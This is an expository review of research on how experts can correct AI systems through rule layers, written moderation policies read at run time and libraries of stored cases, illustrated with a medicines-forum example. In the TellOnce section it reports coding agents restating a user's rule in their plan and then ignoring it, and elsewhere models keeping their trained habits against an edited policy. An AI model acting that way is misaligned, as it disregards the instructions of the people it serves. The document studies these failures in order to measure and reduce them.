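Agent Gym, a framework Omran and colleagues built at Google Cloud, applies such rules to an existing agent's output without changing the agent. Their example agent processes invoices and records the vendor, the amounts, the result of each check and the final decision in separate fields. A correction rule triggers only when all of its conditions on these fields hold. The framework offers 21 kinds of condition, including whether a field is empty, contains a phrase, exceeds a number or matches another field. The conditions are checked without a language model,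 so the same output always triggers the same rules.

Once a rule applies, it can correct the output in one of three ways.

- If the right value is always the same, the software writes it into the field.
- If the right value depends on the document, a language model works out the values of specified fields and leaves the rest alone.
- If the agent stopped too early, a language model continues from that point and produces a complete new output.

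Suppose the agent rejects a plumber's invoice at the first check for lacking a work order number, although the plumber's contract makes one unnecessary. A rule could change "rejected" to "accepted", but the invoice would then skip the later checks on the tax number and the arithmetic. A better rule would have a language model resume the work after the first check. The company can rely on this rule to detect the next such invoice, but the language model may still make a mistake in the remaining steps.

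An expert looks at a case and describes the error in ordinary language, and a language model proposes a rule, including the conditions under which it applies. Before the expert reviews the rule, ordinary software runs three checks that the model cannot skip. It first confirms that the rule has a valid format. It then checks that the rule applies to the case the expert complained about, and has the model broaden the conditions if it doesn't. Finally, it tries the rule on a sample of other cases. If the rule affects any that it should not, the model narrows it, for example by adding the vendor's name or a range of amounts. After three unsuccessful rounds, the expert sees the rule with a warning. No rule takes effect until the expert approves it.

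This resembles the cornerstone check but gives the expert less say over the other cases. With ripple-down rules, the expert looks at a stored case that the new rule would affect and decides whether it should change, whereas Agent Gym tries to remove the overlap automatically. If a second plumber has the same kind of contract, adding the first plumber's name to the rule would remove the overlap but leave the second plumber's invoices wrong.

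Omran and colleagues offer a working program and a suite of software tests as evidence that the framework is viable. They report no measurements of whether it made invoice handling more accurate, how long experts took to create a rule, or how good their rules were. The program also doesn't yet track how each rule performs after approval, so an expert would need another way to notice that a rule had started to do harm.

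### Having a model draft the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, as Wang and colleagues' lay participants found with their comment filters. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) gives most of the writing to a language model. The model receives a description of the task and some labeled examples, then drafts rules that ordinary software can run. In the experiments, these were regular expressions, which are exact descriptions of text patterns. One of them matches "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits, a common way of citing cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

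The model also revises the rules after seeing where they fail. RuleChef withholds some labeled examples from the model and accepts a revision only if the F1 score on those examples does not fall or precision improves. The finished rules run without the model. They took 0.6 milliseconds to process a passage, while a language model prompted with the task took about 1.5 seconds.

Kovács and colleagues tested RuleChef on finding personal information in the court's decisions. They divided the information into types with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, and types defined by meaning, such as people, places and organizations. The table shows how the F1 score (0 to 100) changed as they added steps to the process.

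| How the model produced the rules | Regular formats | Defined by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| With revisions after errors | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| With revisions that also had to pass the held-out test | 83.5 | 44.4 |

Without the held-out test, revision made the rules for regular formats worse. The model tended to write patterns that fitted the errors it had just been given but failed on other cases. A person who fixes one complaint after another can easily make the same mistake.

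Even the tested rules miss a lot. On 127 complete decisions, a set of 22 rules found 72% of the personal information, while a neural network fine-tuned for the task found 92%. Both would still need a human check for anonymization, because one remaining name can identify a person. Rules are more attractive when the system can hand off the cases they do not cover. In a test on bank customers' questions, RuleChef's rules covered only 62.5% but were correct on 97.6% of those, so a bank could send the rest to a slower model.

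A domain expert can edit RuleChef's rules directly or attach a comment for the model to act on. To test the comments, the researchers wrote one sentence about each of three faulty rules. The rule for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. The repair took 92 seconds, and the F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. The scores for the other two types rose by 3.4 and 0.6 points, while the score for demographic details, which had no comment, fell by 2.7 points. Repeated runs of the system vary by about 3 points, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The large gain shows that a single sentence can repair a faulty rule, but the researchers wrote the comments themselves and knew how the rules worked.

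A system can also turn corrections into short programs. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes an assistant that sometimes has to derive a value from tables of trial results before it can answer. The researchers supplied the correct values for 299 questions, and the system wrote and tested 24 programs to derive such values. On 1,201 other questions, the F1 score for derived values rose from 77.9% to 84.9%, and the share of answer tables that were entirely correct rose from 52.6% to 68.5%. The system did not get better at selecting the relevant trials, even though it had stored 72 approved searches. Because the corrections came from an answer key, the experiment shows how much accurate corrections can help with new questions, but not how accurate busy clinicians' corrections would be. The system is designed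 to have experts approve the learned rules.

Other experts may be willing to judge results but not to comment on rules. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from safety rules that experts have written for AI agents and revises them using only records of the agents' actions that people have labeled safe or unsafe. Suppose a rule blocks every command that deletes files, and reviewers mark many of the blocked commands as safe. The software looks for a feature that separates these false alarms from the real dangers. If it finds that the safe commands delete only temporary files, it adds an exception for such commands. When the rule misses a danger, the software can drop a condition or add a second rule.

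Ma and colleagues report that the F1 score of the rules rose from 0.698 to 0.980 for agents that run code and from 0.493 to 0.933 for simulated household robots. The original rules for code agents had mainly raised false alarms, while those for robots had missed two thirds of the dangers, so the method reduced both kinds of error. The exact gains are doubtful because the published error counts do not fit a single held-out test. For code, the counts imply 38 unsafe records in the test of the original rules but 48 in the test of the revised rules. For robots, the test appears to include all 52 unsafe records in the collection, even though the software should have used some of them to revise the rules.

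### Checking whether a model follows a rule

Some corrections concern how an agent should work, and software cannot easily apply them to a finished output. For example, a user might tell a coding agent to clean up temporary files before it finishes. The system can add this rule to the agent's instructions, but the agent may not follow it.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected about two months of one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behavior conflicted with a correction from the user. They turned 19 of these into test tasks, removed the user's preference from the instructions, and defined 29 checks for whether the agent followed it anyway. Six models then attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

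| What the agent had besides the task | Share of preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, compiled into checks | 70.1% |

Agents given all the rules still failed to follow nearly half of the preferences. Removing the irrelevant rules did not help, so the number of instructions was probably not the only cause. Sometimes an agent repeated a rule in its plan and then did not follow it. Compiling the rules into checks raised compliance by about 16 percentage points, but agents still failed to follow three preferences in ten. Part of the gain may have come from clearer wording, since the compiled rules were also more explicit about when they applied.

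TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built on these findings, first decides whether a correction is meant to last and where it applies. It compares the correction with the existing rules and may revise one of them instead of adding another. It then tries to write a check, which can be a short program if the requirement is simple and has no exceptions. If the requirement depends on meaning, a second language model examines the evidence. When TellOnce cannot produce a reliable check, it gives the agent the rule only as text, and if the correction is still unclear, it does not use the rule.

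Before using a check, TellOnce generates some examples that comply with the rule, some that violate it and some to which it does not apply. A separate call to a language model labels these examples without seeing the intended answers. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels match the intended answers and the check gives the expected result on every example. If an action or draft later fails the check, TellOnce can block the action or send the draft back for revision. It limits the number of revisions so that an agent cannot get stuck trying to satisfy a rule.

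In a larger experiment, three simulated users corrected agents during a set of practice tasks, and the researchers then tested the agents on new tasks without corrections. On ClawArena, a benchmark in which the available information keeps changing, the checks reduced the share of rounds with a violation by about 15 to 16 percentage points for each of three models, compared with the same rules as text. But the weakest model still violated a preference in 68.8% of rounds. In travel planning, the rules as text had already reduced violations to 14% to 17%, and the checks reduced them by only another 0.7 to 2.7 points. The agents did the tasks themselves about as well as before.

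Checks therefore seem most useful for long or complicated work in which an agent loses sight of its instructions. They also require more computation, and Zhou and colleagues did not give each method the same amount. Coding preferences are probably also easier to check than many professional ones. Software can look for temporary files, but another model would have to judge whether a reply to a grieving patient is gentle enough.

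### What rules cannot reach

A rule can use only features that software can test. AutoSpec has between 16 and 24 of these for each kind of agent, and it cannot write an exception for temporary files unless someone has already written a test that recognizes them. The pharmacist has the same problem. The rule should depend on whether the poster offers to hand over the medicine, and phrases such as "want them" are only rough signs of an offer. The forum could ask a language model whether the post contains an offer and use the answer as a condition. That would bring the rule closer to the principle, but the rule would fail whenever the model misread the post.

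Interactions between rules also remain a problem, although each system limits them. Ripple-down rules confine an exception to the branch where the error occurred. Agent Gym allows only one rule to act on any one part of the output. RuleChef applies the rule with the higher priority or, if the priorities are equal, the one that was more precise on the held-out examples. To allow for small samples, it uses the lower end of the range in which a rule's true precision plausibly lies. At the usual 95% confidence level, a rule that was right in 2 cases out of 2 gets about 34%, while one that was right in 95 out of 100 gets about 89%. This stops a rule that was right by chance in a few cases from overriding a well-tested one, but it may also keep a correct rule for a rare case from taking effect when a more general rule gives a different answer.

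A rule that corrects a model's output does not change the model's tendency to make the mistake. If the forum's model mistakes questions about leftover tablets for offers, a rule can restore the posts that contain "return", but the model will still misread "Who takes back old pills?" It will also repeat the mistake if the forum asks it to write a warning to the member. Omran and colleagues recommend that engineers move a correction into the agent itself once its rule applies all the time, and then retire the rule. A rule left in place can cause new errors. For instance, a rule that adds a safety warning to every reply will add a second one once the model has learned to include its own.

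## Written policies that the model reads at run time

Some principles are hard to turn into conditions that ordinary software can test, but an expert can still write them out as a policy that a language model reads at run time, meaning each time it makes a decision. On the medicines forum, the software would send the model a single input containing a task instruction (such as "Decide whether this post violates the policy, and answer 'remove' or 'leave up'"), the policy, and the member's post. The model does not retain the policy after it answers, so the software sends the full text again with the next post. An edit therefore takes effect at once and requires no training.

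The pharmacist's revision might look like this:

- Before: "Remove posts that offer prescription medicines."
- After: "Remove posts in which the writer offers to give or sell prescription medicines to another person. Leave up questions about where to return leftover medicines, unless the writer also offers to pass them on."

Keyword rules could only approximate this distinction. The exception for the word "return" let through "I return home on Friday with leftover sleeping pills. Who needs some?" but did not cover "Who takes back old pills?" A model that can interpret the new text should remove the first and leave up the second. But it may still apply the policy in ways the pharmacist did not intend.

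### Models trained to apply any policy

Older moderation classifiers learn to imitate labels that people have assigned to thousands of posts according to a policy, but they don't receive the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two language models that take the policy as part of their input. Anyone may download and modify them, and according to OpenAI the larger one fits on a single H100, a data-center chip. Each model returns a decision and its written reasoning, which the operator can inspect.

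OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. During training, the model labeled content under written policies and received a reward when its labels matched human experts' judgments. OpenAI wanted the model to learn to apply policies in general, so that an operator could write a new policy without retraining it.

In an internal OpenAI test, the models had to classify each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if every label was right. Both models beat gpt-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model. They also did slightly better on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, but slightly worse on ToxicChat, a collection of messages from chatbot users. None of the three tests measured what happens when someone edits a policy.

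OpenAI also names two limitations. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still be more accurate, especially for complex risks. Reasoning about every item is also slow and uses a lot of computation, up to 16% of the total in some of the company's recent launches. To reduce this, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out the content worth examining. The forum could likewise use a classifier to send only posts about medicines to the language model, but edits to the policy would then not affect posts that the classifier missed.

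In March 2026, OpenAI published six policies written as prompts for these models, on subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) credits outside organizations, including the child-safety group Common Sense Media, with helping decide what the policies should cover and how to treat borderline cases. A small forum can copy and adapt such a policy, which it could not easily do with a trained classifier. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, because the work requires knowledge of both the subject and AI.

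### The arguments for and against policy-as-prompt

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, make the case for this approach from their experience at Spotify. When a platform trains a classifier on labeled posts, a change of policy makes some old labels wrong, and relabeling all the posts is often impractical. If the model reads the policy directly, the platform can skip the relabeling and respond quickly to new kinds of content. Policy specialists and engineers also work on the same text, so less of the policy's meaning can get lost between them.

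The labeled dataset had an advantage, though, because the mistakes of individual annotators partly cancel out across thousands of labels, whereas a badly worded sentence in a prompt can affect every decision it applies to. Human staff and the model also both have to follow the same text, and the model may miss things that people would understand from context. The platform can find out whether the model has understood the policy only by comparing its decisions with those of experts. Tools like PolicyPad let experts start doing this while they write. Palla and colleagues also worry that platforms will start choosing policies because a model can apply them easily.

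Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a prompt cannot guarantee how a model will behave. One reason is that the model receives other instructions besides the expert's text. Developers train models to put the developer's instructions ahead of those from the business using the model, and the business's instructions ahead of users' messages. Suppose the supplier of the forum's model has instructed it to treat every informal exchange of medicines as dangerous. The model might then ignore the pharmacist's exception, and the pharmacist might never learn why, since suppliers can keep their instructions confidential.

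Their other objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. Human moderators discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and notice when a community's norms change. If a model takes over, they lose the practice that taught them when a rule needed revising. Volunteer moderators may also keep the prompt secret so that members cannot evade its rules, but then the community can no longer debate them. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for the decisions it makes.

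The paper reports no new experiments. The severity of each problem depends on the setup. A forum that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no supplier's instructions that take priority over its policy. If it also keeps an appeals process and has the pharmacist read posts regularly, it retains much of the human judgment that the paper defends. The model may still have habits from training that conflict with the policy.

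### Whether decisions follow an edited policy

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, looked for such habits in two small downloadable models. The models sorted health claims and social media posts into "remove" and "allow", first without any criteria and then under a looser or stricter policy. They reversed between 10% and 80% of the decisions that the researchers counted as conflicting with the new policy. The lowest figure came from a test in which a model was supposed to remove more health claims. These figures appear to exaggerate the models' resistance. In every test, the conflicts counted under the looser policy and those counted under the stricter one add up to the total number of cases. The conflicts must therefore include decisions that should have stayed the same, such as allowing an inoffensive post under a policy against offensive ones.

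A more direct test keeps the content fixed and changes only the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 265 images and 28 policies. For example, one policy allowed nudity in medical education, while another, for a family service, banned it everywhere. The main score rewarded a model only if it judged the same image correctly under both a policy that allowed it and one that did not. A model that ignored the policy would therefore score zero, however well it recognized risky images.

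Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8%, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6%. Much of the problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy, as one small model was right 57.7% of the time but scored zero on the paired measure. People who judged the images were right about 89% of the time. Newer models may do better, and text may be easier than images, but the results suggest that an expert should test a revision on cases from both sides of the new boundary, such as a question about returning tablets and a similar post that offers them.

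Models also have trouble identifying exactly which rules a text breaks. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies of about 20 rules. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, named the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the policy itself.

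Requiring the model to judge every rule correctly is a very strict measure. A model that judged each of 20 independent rules correctly 97% of the time would get all 20 right in only 54% of cases. A forum that only needs to decide whether to remove a post or leave it up can tolerate some of these errors. In one test in *AdaGuard* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether a text broke a user-written policy in 76.1% of cases but identified the exact rules in only 52.7%. A forum that tells members which rule they broke would also need the model to identify the rule correctly.

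A model's explanation may not show whether an expert's revision has worked. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups now use with pride. Only the systems that took their policy from the prompt could be steered. When the researchers added definitions of proud and hostile uses, the explanations changed more than the decisions. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, but the pharmacist should still check whether the right posts stay up, even if the model's reasoning repeats the new sentence perfectly.

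### Written instructions compared with examples

An operator can also put past decisions in the prompt instead of a written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The set contains 1,000 random posts, 1,000 posts Bluesky had labeled as harmful, 1,000 similar posts it had not labeled, and 1,000 posts from verified organizations. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

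To test written policies, the models were given short definitions of Bluesky's labels, with or without the reasons behind the policy and detailed rules for applying it. To test examples, they were given ten past decisions for each label and ten safe posts. The table shows the results on the random posts with the full written policy and with the most typical examples of each label.

| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
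|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Written policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | Not applicable | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The two approaches were about equally good for the best model, but examples made Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 flag more posts, both correctly and incorrectly. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so labeling a few posts differently would noticeably change these scores. The differences in speed and cost are clearer. With examples, Gemma 4 took more than six times as long, and labeling the posts with Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.6 cost about three times as much. Much of this came from processing the images in the examples, so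 the increases would probably be smaller for a text-only forum.

The written approach worked better with detailed rules. With only the short definitions, the models flagged far too many posts, and adding the details roughly halved the number they flagged. For the pharmacist, this is a reason to spell out exceptions. But when the researchers asked two models to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions, 40% of its 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have applied to the posts, and a model may use a rule without citing it.

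Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, also read the same policy differently. When they disagreed about whether a post was rude, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Two researchers who reviewed the disagreements often could not agree on which model was right, so at least some of the ambiguity was in the policy. Majumdar and colleagues did not test edits to the policy, and they list the effect of policy changes as an open question.

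### Chains of exceptions

The pharmacist's new policy has one exception inside another: remove offers, but leave up questions about returns, unless the writer also offers the medicine. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied longer chains of exceptions. In an invented law on spacecraft crews, a pilot needs a licence and 500 flight hours. Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt, but not on orbital missions, and pilots with 1,000 hours are always exempt. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this pilot every time.

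The researchers tested eight models but didn't run every model on every set of rules. The table shows how many cases six of them got wrong in March 2026 and in April. The insurance cases concern an invented policy with five levels of exceptions, and the researchers added 16 of these cases between the two rounds.

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
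|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 0 of 68 | Not tested | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 68 (10%) | 1 of 68 (1%) | Not tested | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 68 (9%) | 8 of 68 (12%) | Not tested | 2 of 74 (3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 68 | Not tested | 2 of 58 (3%) | 0 of 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 of 68 (25%) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 12 of 58 (21%) | 9 of 74 (12%) |

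By April, the strongest models had almost stopped making mistakes, while cheaper ones still made many. On 20 harder insurance cases, Opus 4.7 got two wrong. GPT-5.4 got one wrong at its default setting and none when the researchers had it reason before answering. Some results changed between March and April even though the model's name and the prompt stayed the same. A policy can therefore start or stop working without being edited, as it can when an operator replaces the base model.

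For someone revising a policy, the most useful result is that a correct instruction made a model less accurate. In March, the researchers told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption independently. The number of eligible pilots it rejected fell from seven to four, but it also approved 20 pilots who did not qualify, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. The instruction addressed the actual mistake, but the model applied it too widely, much as the forum's exemption for the word "leftover" let through real offers. The researchers tried only one such instruction, and GPT-5.4 got just one fewer case right when given the same text.

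### Why small edits make policies long and contradictory

Experts usually revise a policy one complaint at a time, and the easiest fix is to add a sentence. Changing an old sentence seems riskier, because the editor may not know why it is there. Suppose that a few months after the pharmacist's revision, a moderator notices that sellers arrange deals in private and adds, "Remove posts about medicines that invite private messages." The new sentence conflicts with an older one that protects the harmless question "Where can I return leftover tablets? Message me if you know." Ripple-down software would have shown the moderator the stored question before accepting the change, but an ordinary text editor gives no warning.

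Large platforms have much longer policies. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's, about 10,600 in TikTok's and about 26,300 in Meta's. *Arbiter* (2026) reports four contradictions in the instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For example, one part required the agent to always use its to-do list, while the parts about saving and submitting code prohibited using it.

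Other conflicts are less obvious. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) uses the term "soft conflicts" for pairs of instructions that a model could follow together but often doesn't. An instruction to answer completely and another to stay under 50 words might be such a pair. Soft conflicts explain part of the decline in performance as instructions accumulate, but models also have trouble with the number of instructions. The relative effects of conflicts and number probably differ between models, since *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found that adding instructions or conflicts affected model families differently.

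*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how the number of rules affects compliance by asking five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as including or avoiding particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No model followed all 80 rules in more than 2% of essays. This task is harder than moderation in one respect, because every rule applied to every essay, whereas most of a forum's rules don't apply to a given post. That may be why Bluesky's detailed policy helped models even though it contained 177 rules.

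The wording and layout of a policy also affect how a model applies it. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews an experiment that tested models on several close variants of each task and gave credit only if they got every variant right. Even the most robust model, GPT-5, scored 18.3% lower than on the usual test. In moderation, *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that a small change in wording can alter decisions about the same content. An editor who only wants to tidy a sentence may therefore change the outcome for some posts.

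Eliav presented the same rules as plain text, formatted lists, paragraphs and tables, and found that no layout was consistently best. But with 40 rules, the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash followed was 18 percentage points lower when they were in paragraphs than when they were in plain lines. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two others and made no clear difference to the fifth.

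### Remedies that researchers have tested

Software can search a policy for contradictions before anyone uses it. *Arbiter* divided Claude Code's instructions into 56 blocks and compared them using fixed checks and a language model. It found 21 possible problems, including duplicates, unclear priorities and the four contradictions. On the forum, such a check could show the moderator that the new sentence about private messages conflicts with the pharmacist's. Someone would still have to decide which sentence should take priority and rewrite the policy.

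Two simpler remedies change only how the prompt presents the rules. Zhang and colleagues found that giving a policy more structure helped models apply it. In a 2026 experiment that Kutomanov reviews, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Those instructions concerned the form of an answer, such as its length, so the gain may be smaller for a policy that requires judgment.

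Letting a model reason before it answers also helps. On Song and colleagues' test, reasoning raised the paired score of one Qwen 3.5 model from 18.6% to 29.8%, but it increased the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. Training helped much more. The researchers trained a small model on pairs of prompts with the same image but different policies, teaching it to change its answer when the policy changed. Its paired score rose from 4.8% to 72.1%, and it did almost as well on policies unlike those in its training.

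Other safety training can have the opposite effect. Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a model trained on a fixed list of harms, applied Bluesky's policy less accurately than the general model it was based on. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, although fewer than 3% were harmful. Operators should therefore test a specialized model on their own policy before assuming it will follow edits better than a general one.

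Simpson and colleagues propose handling chains of exceptions by having a language model extract the facts and ordinary software apply the rules. Their company sells such a system. Its perfect score on their own cases is little evidence of accuracy because the system's rules defined the right answers. On 949 questions from LegalBench, a public test of legal reasoning, it was two to three percentage points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was much larger, but mostly because that model did badly with the test's standard prompt. The model can still misread the facts, as it can with a forum rule that relies on it to recognize offers, but it can no longer apply the exceptions in the wrong order because the software applies them.

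## Stored cases and corrections that the model retrieves

Each exception makes a policy longer and harder to apply, and some expert knowledge is difficult to put into a policy. The pharmacist may recognize a disguised offer of painkillers immediately but struggle to define one. The forum could instead store the pharmacist's decisions and corrections outside the model and have software look up the relevant ones for each new post. The pharmacist could then change the system's behavior by adding, relabeling or deleting entries, without lengthening the policy or retraining the model.

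Stored entries can affect a decision in two main ways. Some systems choose the answer by a vote among similar past cases, without a language model making the final decision. In others, a language model reads the retrieved entries, which may be past cases or short lessons drawn from corrections, before it answers.

### How software finds similar cases

Most of these systems search by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, that a neural network computes from a text. The network's training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Software computes the embedding of every stored case in advance, computes another for each new post, and retrieves the cases closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two lists a and b:

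cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top part multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom part multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The highest possible similarity is 1. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0.

With this kind of search, "Who takes back old pills?" can match a stored question about returning leftover tablets even though the two share no important words. But texts with similar meanings sometimes need opposite decisions. For example, the search may rate an offer of leftover tablets as similar to a question about returning them, because both concern the same subject. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) tested embedding search on facts that were nearly identical in meaning but differed in the detail that mattered.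 The search ranked the right fact first only 20% of the time.

### Cases that vote on the answer

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an early retrieval-based moderation system from Meta, searches a library for the two safe and two unsafe examples most similar to each user's prompt. A fine-tuned language model then reads all four and classifies the prompt. Changes to the library take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days or weeks. On prompts from an unfamiliar source, switching to a library of 1,691 new examples raised the system's score from 0.229 to 0.791, on a scale where 1 means perfect precision at every level of recall. Some of the new examples came from the same source as the test prompts, so the gain shows how much a library can help once someone has labeled relevant cases.

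*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes the language model from the final decision. The system, developed at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, processes a post in four steps.

1. **Extraction.** A model called NoteCap turns the post's text, images, video and speech into a structured record. The record contains about six to eight suspicious passages in their original words, a summary of the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression, such as a complaint.
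2. **Embedding.** Another model computes an embedding from this record.
3. **Search.** Software retrieves the most similar cases from the library, 16 of them in the main experiment.
4. **Voting.** Each retrieved case votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post.

Each case has its own threshold for "similar enough". Let s be the similarity between the new post and a retrieved case, and let τ be that case's threshold. The number of votes for a label is then:

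votes(label) = number of retrieved cases with that label for which s ≥ τ

The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, CaseLaw picks the one whose voting cases are more similar to the post on average. If no case reaches its threshold, a human decides.

Developers test different thresholds on posts with known labels to find a balance between catching violations and avoiding flagging harmless posts. A case that only implies a violation gets a higher threshold, so it votes only on posts that closely resemble it.

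Suppose the forum used this method with five retrieved cases, and a member asked, "Where do I take leftover sleeping pills?" The similarities and thresholds below are invented.

| Stored case | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where can I return leftover tablets? Message me if you know." | Leave up | 0.91 | 0.80 | Yes |
| "Which pharmacy takes back old antibiotics?" | Leave up | 0.88 | 0.80 | Yes |
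| "The pharmacy won't let me return these leftover tablets. Message me if you want them." | Remove | 0.86 | 0.82 | Yes |
| "Leftover painkillers, message me." | Remove | 0.84 | 0.90 | No |
| "I return home on Friday with leftover sleeping pills. Who needs some?" | Remove | 0.83 | 0.88 | No |

The question stays up by two votes to one. Without thresholds, it would have been removed by three votes to two. Now suppose the forum opens a separate page for take-back questions and wants them off the main board. The pharmacist relabels the first two cases "remove", and the same question is now removed by three votes to none, without anyone editing a rule, a prompt or a model. The stored cases determine the decision, whereas the cornerstone cases of ripple-down rules only help an expert check a new rule.

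The extraction step greatly affects accuracy. In a test on 2,000 posts, Lu and colleagues got 66.0% precision and 68.8% recall for safe posts when they computed embeddings directly from the original content, and 85.6% and 88.0% when they used NoteCap's records. Most forums don't have a model like NoteCap. When the researchers used GPT-6.1-sol for extraction instead, the five closest cases changed between repeated runs for about one post in ten, although the decisions were still fairly accurate.

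### A test with a changed policy

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts about relations between men and women. Moderators gave each post one of four risk levels according to how antagonistic it was. The researchers then introduced four exemptions, including one for posts about the pain of missing someone and one for posts that only give legal information. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%.

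CaseLaw's library contained the 40,000 training posts. The researchers updated the labels of the affected cases. The table shows precision and recall, averaged over the four risk levels, on 5,000 other posts.

| System | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
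| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Language model with examples from the old library | 64.9% | 64.9% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Language model with policy information but no examples | 49.8% | 49.8% | 45.9% | 46.1% |

CaseLaw's results before and after the policy change are good evidence that relabeling can update the system to a new policy. The comparison with the other systems is much weaker evidence, because the researchers deliberately left the old library unchanged in one of them. They also do not say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model or relabeled Class-RAG's library after the change.

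The size of the declines suggests that nobody updated the fine-tuned model for the new policy. A model that was right about 77% of the time and kept applying the old policy would still be right on about 77% of the posts whose labels had not changed. Those posts make up four fifths of the total, so it would score about 62% overall, plus a little for old mistakes that happened to match the new labels. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over risk levels, but it is close to the fine-tuned model's score of about 65%. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a relabeled case library is more accurate than a model retrained on the same new labels.

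### How much labeling a case library needs

The method that Lu and colleagues call training-free needs extensive preparation before it can work without further training. Twenty experienced moderators labeled the 50,000 posts in five rounds. In each round, reviewers rechecked a random 10% of the labels, and the moderators had to revise their work unless agreement exceeded 95%. The team also needed 100,000 annotated posts to train NoteCap, though it can reuse NoteCap when the policy changes.

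If the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed new labels. Assuming 30 seconds per case, relabeling them would take about 67 hours of expert work. Retraining a classifier would require similar labels, so the method mainly saves the training run and the new release.

Moderators also have to find the affected cases. Lu and colleagues suggest searching the library with a few typical examples and some keywords, then checking the results by hand. In their experiment, the search could not miss any affected cases because annotators had already marked every post in the collection that qualified for an exemption. In practice, a search may miss some, which would still count as votes for the old policy.

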